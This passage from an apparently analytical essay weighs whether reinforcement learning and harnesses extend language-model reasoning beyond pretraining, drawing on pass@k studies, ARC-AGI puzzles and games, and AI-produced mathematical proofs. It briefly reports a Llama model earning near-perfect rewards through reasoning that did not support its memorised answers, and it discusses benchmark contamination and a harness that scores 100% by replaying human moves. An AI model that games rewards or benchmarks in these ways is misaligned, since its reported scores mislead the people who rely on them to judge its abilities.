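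The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, two of the trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

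Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already had a reasonable probability of producing the trained models' solutions, and that six RLVR algorithms performed similarly. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", which is the elicitation reading. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

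Some of these benchmarks had little room to show an expansion. Before any RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B already solves about 95% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, within 256 tries. RLVR could therefore raise that score by only about five percentage points, but could lower it by far more. Zhang and colleagues' shorter problems have the same limitation.

Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 256 tries, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that could rule out most of the numbers would do much better, even if it could not solve the problem.

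Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with an average accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid chain. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing inflates the scores somewhat but probably does not explain why the base models catch up. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

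### How training loses solutions

At large k, the trained model can fall below the base model, whereas one would expect the two to match if RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this loss to problems that the base model solves roughly between once in 500 tries and once in ten. For the problems in this range that it solves least often, most groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training rewards it.

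Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO and tested it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In a modified version of the training, if all eight of the base model's answers to a problem were wrong, the training ignored the rewards for that problem and instead penalised drift from the base model's behaviour.

| Tries per problem | Base model | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
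| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO scores only 0.8 points below the base model at 256 tries, about the typical difference between training runs, so the result is better described as a tie. Zhou reports a much larger loss of 39 points on the rarely solved problems alone, but the paper's counts of lost problems are hard to reconcile with one another. The results for the modified version are more informative because its lead over ordinary GRPO was similar in all three runs. It also beat the base model at 256 tries, so RLVR can avoid a loss of coverage.

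Longer training can further reduce the share of problems a model solves within many tries. In a single comparison, Zhou stopped ordinary GRPO after 300 updates instead of 1,000. Both versions of the model solved 25.0% of the problems on one try, but within 256 tries the version stopped early solved 70.2%, compared with 68.4% for the fully trained one.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the loss of coverage to the training data. Worked solutions often take one of several plausible routes without explaining the choice. To isolate the effect of this, they trained small models to imitate solutions to puzzles such as "n = 10, m = n + 12, l = n + 19, j = l + 17, x = j + 2; what is x?" Two chains of calculation start at n, but only the one through l leads to x. Some solutions started at n and took the correct branch without explaining why.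 Others worked backwards from x, which leaves only one path to follow.

Models that learned from the backward solutions soon solved nearly everything and kept doing so. With the forward solutions, accuracy on a single try kept rising, but accuracy over many tries rose and then fell. The models had become confident in their choice of branch even when it was wrong. Adding a short reason for each choice prevented the fall. Nguyen and colleagues report the same contrast between forward and backward solutions under RLVR, although most of their experiments use imitation.

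The models could often still produce the missing solutions. Models that had lost coverage on GSM8K regained much of it when software started each answer with a token picked at random from the model's eight most probable first tokens. In a related test on models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, starting the answer with "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60% on sums in unusual number bases. These models could do the sums but often did not use the slower style of reasoning that worked.

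This weakens pass@k as a measure of ability. A model may score low at large k because it has lost a method or because it rarely starts an answer in the way that leads to the method. If RLVR has made a model's first few words more uniform, its 256 tries are less varied, and the comparison favours base models.

### Making unsolved problems solvable

Cai and colleagues tried to extend coverage by giving the model help with problems it could not solve. They sampled 256 answers to each of about 1,950 training problems, repeated this twice, and sorted the problems by how many tries the model needed. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions for a few of the problems that were barely within reach or just beyond it. They trained the model on these solutions, then applied GRPO using problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times, using only 60 to 103 worked solutions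 per model in total.

Across five models and three tests, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. That small average conceals large differences:

| Model and test | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | With worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
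| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Ordinary RLVR tripled Qwen3-8B's coverage of AIME 2025, which conflicts with a general rule that RLVR can't extend coverage. It also lowered Llama's MATH500 score by 18 points, a larger drop than any cited above from Yue and colleagues.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 113 of the training problems in all 256 tries. After the three cycles, it could solve 77 of them, but it could no longer solve 9 other training problems. The model had practised on these problems, so the test results are better evidence of a general improvement.

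Even that evidence may be weak. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model with 256 tries could guess some answers correctly. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. A version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained to reason solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try. Perhaps it reached its length limit before finishing its answers. If so, some of the gains may come from finishing more answers rather than solving harder problems.

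The gains also don't come from reinforcement learning alone, since the worked solutions added information from a stronger model. The results still pose a problem for the view that pretraining sets the limit, because fewer than about a hundred examples were enough to extend what several models could do. A defender of the elicitation reading could reply that so few examples can only have helped the models use methods they already had.

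Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Zhou's early-stopping result suggests that controlling the training matters as much as its length, at least for ordinary GRPO.

### Large gains from little training

If a model improves greatly after very little training, it probably had most of the ability already. Yang's (2026) dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate reasoning on just 1,000 problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. About half of the final answers in the training examples were wrong, so the model seems to have learned how to work through problems rather than particular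 answers.

Yang infers that "reasoning capability must already be latent in the pretrained weights" and that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. The experiment supports the first statement much better than the second. The examples were long chains of thought from Google's Gemini, so they contained a lot of information about how to reason. A comparable model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, so training could still improve results beyond what the first thousand examples achieved. And a rise in single-try accuracy doesn't establish whether the trained model solved problems that the original never could.

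Reinforcement learning can have large effects with even fewer problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on eight mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 32.1 points. Training it on eight science problems instead raised its MATH500 accuracy by 32.3 points, although so few science problems can't have taught it much mathematics. Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly, since Yue and colleagues found that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt includes no examples.

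Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited how much the model itself could change. Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's billions of parameters. They froze these and changed each weight matrix W, a large table of parameters, only through a few added numbers:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W already has its strongest effects, and each P_i is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which many weight matrices share. The smallest of the main experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used 13 such numbers. Together they take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text.

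Training those 13 numbers with GRPO raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the smaller update achieved about two-thirds of the gain. The researchers took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from another team, so differences in testing may account for part of the smaller update's gain. For GSM8K, the paper gives two baselines, 76% and 88.2%, for what appears to be the same model. Accuracy after training was about 91%, an improvement of 15 points over the first baseline but less than 4 over the second.

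Twenty-six bytes of trained parameters can't hold a description of how to solve competition problems, so nearly all of the necessary method must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may change only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. But these gains were again measured with a single try at each problem. The number of trained parameters limits how much information training can add, but combining two familiar steps in a new way might require very little information.

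Changes inside a model also suggest that GRPO mostly reuses existing mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, became active in a small Qwen model's reasoning during training. Training the model to imitate worked solutions activated many new heads, and most stayed active. GRPO activated relatively few, and many of these later dropped out. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes better use of existing pathways rather than building new ones. This evidence is indirect, because we can't tell from the number of newly active heads whether the resulting solution is new.

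### Why Qwen learns more than Llama

The same training often works much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. They mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained problems similar to those in the tests. If so, some of the evidence for hidden ability may be evidence of contamination instead.

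Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models under weak supervision, meaning very few problems, partly wrong answer keys, or rewards for matching the model's own most common answer. When trained on eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized for mathematics kept improving on them for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stopped improving after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Qwen also tolerated answer keys that were up to 70% wrong in mathematics and science, while Llama did worse once half the answers were wrong.

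Llama had reached nearly perfect rewards on its eight problems, but often through reasoning that did not support its answers, which it had apparently memorised. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain the failure. Qwen's advantage depended on the subject. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also coped badly with wrong answer keys and benefited more from extra problems. The graded reading predicts this, and differences between the companies' methods can't explain it because the comparison is within one family of models.

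To test whether pretraining causes the difference, Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained this model and the original on 43,500 problems, with either full chains of thought or only the final solutions. Finally, they trained all the versions with GRPO under weak supervision.

The version with both the extra pretraining and the full chains of thought improved most in every setting, and its progress during training came to resemble Qwen's. Extra pretraining followed by final solutions alone gave only modest gains with wrong answer keys, and failed with few problems or majority voting. Chains of thought without the extra pretraining helped a little in those two settings, but not with wrong answer keys.

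The model therefore needed examples of reasoning as well as knowledge of mathematics. This fits *ARC-AGI-3*, which ties models to the reasoning chains in their training, but it counts against the narrower claim that the pretraining corpus sets the limit, since Llama got those examples after pretraining. Weak supervision is a demanding test, though, and the ordinary Llama models also made meaningful progress when given correct answers and at least 512 problems. The experiment shows that better pretraining reduces how much feedback a model needs, but it doesn't establish that any problem is out of reach without better pretraining.

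### The size of the experiments

Almost all of this evidence comes from short training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Each of Zhou's runs generated about 2 million answers on eight chips. By contrast, Yang says o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained with reinforcement learning on millions of samples.

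A larger training run could help in two ways. It can sample more answers to each problem, and so reward more of the rare correct ones. It can also move gradually to harder problems as the model improves, so solutions that were once practically impossible have time to become merely rare. Neither benefit is guaranteed, since more updates on the same problems may just make the model's answers more uniform.

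Outsiders can't check which effect dominates in the leading commercial models because their base models are secret. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RLVR methods in use when they wrote. They suggest that continued scaling, better exploration and training in which a model interacts repeatedly with an environment might produce reasoning that the base model lacks.

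## Puzzles built to need almost no knowledge

Researchers can give a commercial model problems that need almost no knowledge without worrying much about which facts were in its secret training data. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose. They assume only core knowledge, the basic concepts of objects, number and simple geometry that children usually acquire before the age of four. If the foundation's claim is right, models should struggle with these puzzles unless they were trained on something similar, while people should be able to solve them without such training.

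### Grid puzzles

Chollet and colleagues describe the format shared by the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and has two attempts. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which models receive as the digits 0 to 9.

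A very easy puzzle of this kind might look like this, with 0 as the background:

```
             Input      Output

Example 1    2 2 0 0    2 2 0 0
             2 0 0 1    2 0 0 0

Example 2    2 0 0 1    0 0 0 1
             0 0 1 1    0 0 1 1

Test         3 3 0 4       ?
             3 3 0 4
```

The first example fits several rules, such as "keep colour 2", "keep the shape on the left" and "keep the larger shape". The second example eliminates the first two, because the surviving shape has colour 1 and is on the right. Applying "keep the larger shape" to the test grid keeps the block of 3s and removes the 4s. Another rule, "delete single cells", also fits both examples but would leave the test grid unchanged. Most people would probably try "keep the larger shape" first, and anyone unsure could use the second attempt to try the other rule.

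The solver can test any candidate rule on the puzzle's examples, so each puzzle comes with something close to a verifier. That meets one of Chollet and colleagues' two conditions for reliable automation. The other condition, coverage, is still in question.

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle combines more steps than a version 1 puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in version 1 and 300 seconds in version 2.

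### Overfitting without leaked answers

The foundation keeps its scoring puzzles private, so a model should have no answers to memorise. But the format is public, and so are 400 training puzzles for practice. OpenAI trained o3, the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, on this public set, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, while GPT-4o had scored 5%.

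A year later, the foundation found signs that models had become familiar with the format. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These are the correct ARC colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material.

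The colour code by itself is weak evidence about reasoning. A person who had practised on the public puzzles would know the colours too, and knowing that 6 is magenta doesn't help anyone find a rule. The bigger concern is that a developer can train a model on the private puzzles' rules without seeing the puzzles. Suppose most rules combine one of 50 ways to pick out a shape with one of 50 things to do with it, which makes 2,500 rules. If a model practises on a million puzzles generated from these parts, each rule will come up about 400 times. Nobody would have published the grids of a private puzzle about the larger of two shapes, but the model would have practised its rule hundreds of times.

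This works only if the private puzzles use much the same rules as the public ones. Chollet and colleagues believe it has happened with both versions, deliberately or by accident, but they say they can't measure how much it helped.

The foundation's 2026 competition gives an idea of how far deliberate preparation can go. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target was 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, within limits on computing. The results came out on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's best of 24.03%. The winning systems run offline, so they can't consult a commercial model. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

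Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain the scores. But the teams built these systems for ARC puzzles, and the 2025 winner had already relied heavily on generated practice puzzles. The result shows that a system can learn to solve unseen puzzles of a known type, whereas the claim is about unfamiliar kinds of task. A small model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, so large-scale pretraining isn't always necessary to solve some of these puzzles.

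### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy so the player can learn the basics. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

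The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

The 25 public games serve as a demonstration. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, at a small risk of leakage. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use largely different mechanics, so practising on lookalikes of the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

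Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. For a completed level, the score is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline, a typical count for people who completed that level on their first try. If people needed 10 moves and the model needs 20, it earns 25%, and if it needs 100 it earns 1%. A cap of 115% per level limits the credit for beating people. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes.

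The foundation then averages the level scores in each game, giving level 2 twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on. In a six-level game, a player who completes only the first level at the human pace scores 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model that scores 60% overall might therefore have won nearly all of the games, rather than 60% of them, but used about 30% more moves than people needed.

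### From under 1% to 100%

These are some of the foundation's official scores from 2026, which it reports only for the semi-private games:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
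| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The two columns differ in what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

The best model in March scored so low that it must rarely have got past the introductory levels. The foundation studied 160 recorded runs by two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the same three kinds of error kept recurring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one of them, in which a model correctly noticed what a single action did but built a false theory of the whole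 game around it.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was completing most levels in fewer moves than people. In a run with the adapter, it used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize attributes much of this to how Astra described the games to itself. Astra wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. With such a description, a model can work out the result of a sequence of moves before making any of them, and the scoring rule does not penalize this planning.

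### What the model is allowed to remember

The importance of memory became clear in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped solve open mathematical problems but scored 7.8% on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by the model's developer, OpenAI, identifies two causes in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

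The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures of the game, because each picture has 4,096 cells. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 moves, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long instead of cutting off the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

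These settings contain no information about the games, so they can't have added any coverage. They also remove a handicap that the human testers didn't have, since people could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. The harness also rewards a useful skill, because a model that writes good notes loses less when its reasoning disappears. But the adapter score is a better measure of whether a model can reason about an unfamiliar game.

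Constantin (2026) goes further in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, crediting the harness with Astra's result. The evidence includes a run with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". Astra scored 96.7% in that run, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Constantin is right that headlines comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from two different tests.

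But the harness explains only part of the improvement, because the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models in the standard harness. With essentially the same memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private ones. Astra seems to have needed both its own abilities and a working memory to score that high. More reasoning could partly make up for poor memory, since Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at both effort levels.

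### Turning a game into a program

Other researchers raised the scores of existing models by changing how the models worked. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model work roughly as a physicist would. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them. The harness tests this program against the record of earlier moves, and the model revises it if a prediction was wrong. Once the program fits the record, the model uses it to plan.

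With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached about 99%. Both results benefit from a generous rerun rule. If the score on a game was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, whereas a human tester had only one attempt.

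The model's parameters were the same in all three GPT-5.6 Sol results, so its training can't have set the limit in the first two. As in Sharma and colleagues' Brainfuck experiment, the model succeeded by converting an unfamiliar task into ordinary code. Although the games may have been new to the model, its training had certainly covered writing programs, comparing their output with observations and fixing the errors.

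High scores on the public games should be treated with caution because anyone can study the games. To make this point, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. Written advice can also replace exploration. In Bedi (2026), *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them.

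Tailoring a harness to known games doesn't necessarily help with others. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model's success on the first game shows that it could read the grids well, so something else must have caused its failure without the harness.

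### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The way it selected the games guarantees this. Its designers built 414 candidate games and tried each on about ten members of the public in San Francisco. They kept a game only if at least two people had completed every level, and revised or dropped the rest.

Such a filter lets through games that most people can't finish. If each person has an independent 20% chance of completing a game, at least two out of ten will complete it about 62% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game, and they vary widely. All ten players completed one game, while only 2 of 14 completed another. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The completion rate is presumably lower for the semi-private games,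 which are harder.

The human baseline also reflects only the people who completed each level, not the average person. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of moves among those people, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. For example, only 4 of 10 players completed the public game ft09, so the baseline for its last level is the third-lowest move count among those four. The other six don't affect that baseline, although an AI that got stuck where they did would score zero for the levels it missed.

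An average player therefore scores far below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's recordings that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but 48% is plausible given that people finished only 42% of their attempts.

Some people may have failed because they lacked patience rather than ability. They received well over $100 for a 90-minute session whatever they did, and only $5 more for each game they finished. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted under six minutes, although players could continue for at least twenty. The foundation noticed that some people gave up on hard games to try easier ones, and it excluded sessions in which people made little effort. With more time and better rewards, people would probably have finished more games.

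So the real gap in spring was between models scoring under 1% and ordinary people scoring perhaps 50%, which was still enormous. In September, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra exceeds parity if the comparison includes all testers, not only the successful ones. Even its 62.7% in the standard harness is above the estimated human average on the easier public games.

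The grid puzzles have the same selection effect. Of the two to ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two solved it, so "100%" is also the combined success of a group.

### New reasoning or familiar games

On one interpretation, these scores refute the bound for tasks of this kind. The semi-private games need no facts from a corpus, their mechanics are new, and the model has to discover the goal for itself, yet Astra completed them more efficiently than most of the people who finished. If coverage means facts or exact solution procedures, these results make the strict reading of the claim very hard to maintain.

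The other reading is that similar games had entered the training data. The foundation warned in its paper that developers could generate lookalike games in large numbers, as they could with grid puzzles, and train models on them. Astra came out more than five months after the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result had drawn OpenAI's attention to the benchmark by July. Surprisingly, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". It may have reasoned in its visible replies instead, but it may also have needed little reasoning because the games resembled ones in its training data.

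Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company's training data is secret. The foundation has not reported anything about Astra comparable to the colour code in Gemini's reasoning. Several companies' models improved sharply within a few months, which could be because they all trained on similar games or because models in general became better at exploring and planning.

Narrow preparation is the less plausible version of this explanation. The harnesses that researchers built around three games worked very well on some others and not at all on the rest. If OpenAI had merely tuned Astra to the 25 public games, its results would probably be just as uneven on the 55 semi-private ones, whose mechanics are largely different. Its score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for such failures. Schema's results also suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 already had most of what the games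 require, even though Sol played them badly in the official harness. These results are for public games, so they are weaker evidence than semi-private scores would be.

Training on thousands of very different games is harder to rule out. But if such training lets a model win 55 games that designers deliberately made unlike one another, it has taught the model a fairly general skill. Someone who thinks pretraining knowledge limits AI reasoning would have to say that the training covered "unfamiliar games" as a category. That is a far looser kind of coverage than knowing a task, and it would apply equally to the human testers, many of whom had presumably played video games.

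A better reply uses Chollet's 2019 definition, by which Astra would be less intelligent than the human testers if it had needed a million generated games to reach their level. This could be true, but we can't tell from the move counts because they leave out training. Even if it is true, it concerns how efficiently the model learned, not what it can now solve.

The games still meet one of the foundation's two conditions, because a model can check whether its actions worked. The games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and finishing a level confirms success. Buntz reports that the foundation itself cites this as a reason a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. A model can test its theory of a game against exact and immediate feedback, an advantage it would lack in most sciences.

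## Open problems and discoveries after the training cutoff

Mathematics can give a model feedback as exact as that from the ARC-AGI-3 games, because software such as the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a formal proof. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems that had been open for decades. The solutions cannot have been in the training data, but most of the ideas and techniques they use may have been. Determining this requires comparing the proofs with the earlier literature.

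### The results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 2013, Hou and Luo simulated a scenario in which the related Euler equations might blow up. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

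Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the approach came from people, but not through pretraining. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup needs no outside force. Terence Tao described this proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

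The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had derived dozens of other results from the hypothesis that no method has an exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted this hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. For a billion numbers, the new step count is less than 2% below n², so the result matters for theory rather than practice. Most of the existing literature would have led a reader not to expect it.

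### Matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, his method takes about n^2.81 operations. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. By 2024, researchers had shown that ω is at most about 2.371. ω can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

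In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 2.25. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication. If one polynomial has a coefficients and another has b, multiplying every pair of coefficients takes ab multiplications. Interpolation, a textbook method, needs only a + b − 1. It evaluates both polynomials at that many points, multiplies the two values at each point and reconstructs the product from the results. This count leaves out additions and multiplications by fixed numbers because they don't affect the exponent.

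OpenAI's proof makes one such multiplication do the work of three smaller ones. The following is a small case, where ε is a tiny number:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(f_0+f_1z)\,(p+\varepsilon q_0z+\varepsilon q_1z^2+rz^3)\\
&\quad=f_0p+(f_1p+\varepsilon f_0q_0)z+\varepsilon(f_1q_0+f_0q_1)z^2+(f_0r+\varepsilon f_1q_1)z^3+f_1r\,z^4.
\end{aligned}$$

The first polynomial has two coefficients and the second has four, so interpolation needs five multiplications. As ε approaches zero, the first two coefficients of the answer approach f₀p and f₁p, and the last two approach f₀r and f₁r. Dividing the middle coefficient by ε gives f₁q₀ + f₀q₁. Calculating these five values directly would take six multiplications. The values are also the entries of three small matrix products, two of a column times a number and one of a row times a column.

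Much of the method was already known. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) traces the general scheme to work by Bini, Schönhage and others from 1979 onwards. In this scheme, an identity computes several products together, possibly with an error that vanishes as some parameter shrinks, and combining many such identities increases the saving. OpenAI's model added an identity that fits a third product into the gap between two others.

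The three products above share the polynomial f, but fast matrix multiplication needs independent products, so the proof has a step that separates products with a common factor. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues call this separation principle a central ingredient (*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, 2026). Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam describe another ingredient, which turns two products of equal size into a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one (*Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, 2026).

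To find the exponent that these ingredients allow, OpenAI's proof uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. The theory assigns a size to every calculation of this kind. If one calculation can be used to carry out another, its size is at least as large, and r independent multiplications have size r. Suppose that multiplying a column of a numbers by a single number has size a^t. Interpolation implies that multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each has size at most 2a − 1. The new ingredients imply that its size is at least a^(4t/3). Therefore

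$$a^{4t/3}\le 2a-1 .$$

This can hold for arbitrarily large a only if 4t/3 is at most 1, so t is at most 3/4. Matrix multiplication involves three dimensions, and when all three count equally, its size is n^(3t), which is at most n^(9/4). A theorem of Strassen's turns this limit on sizes into a limit on ω.

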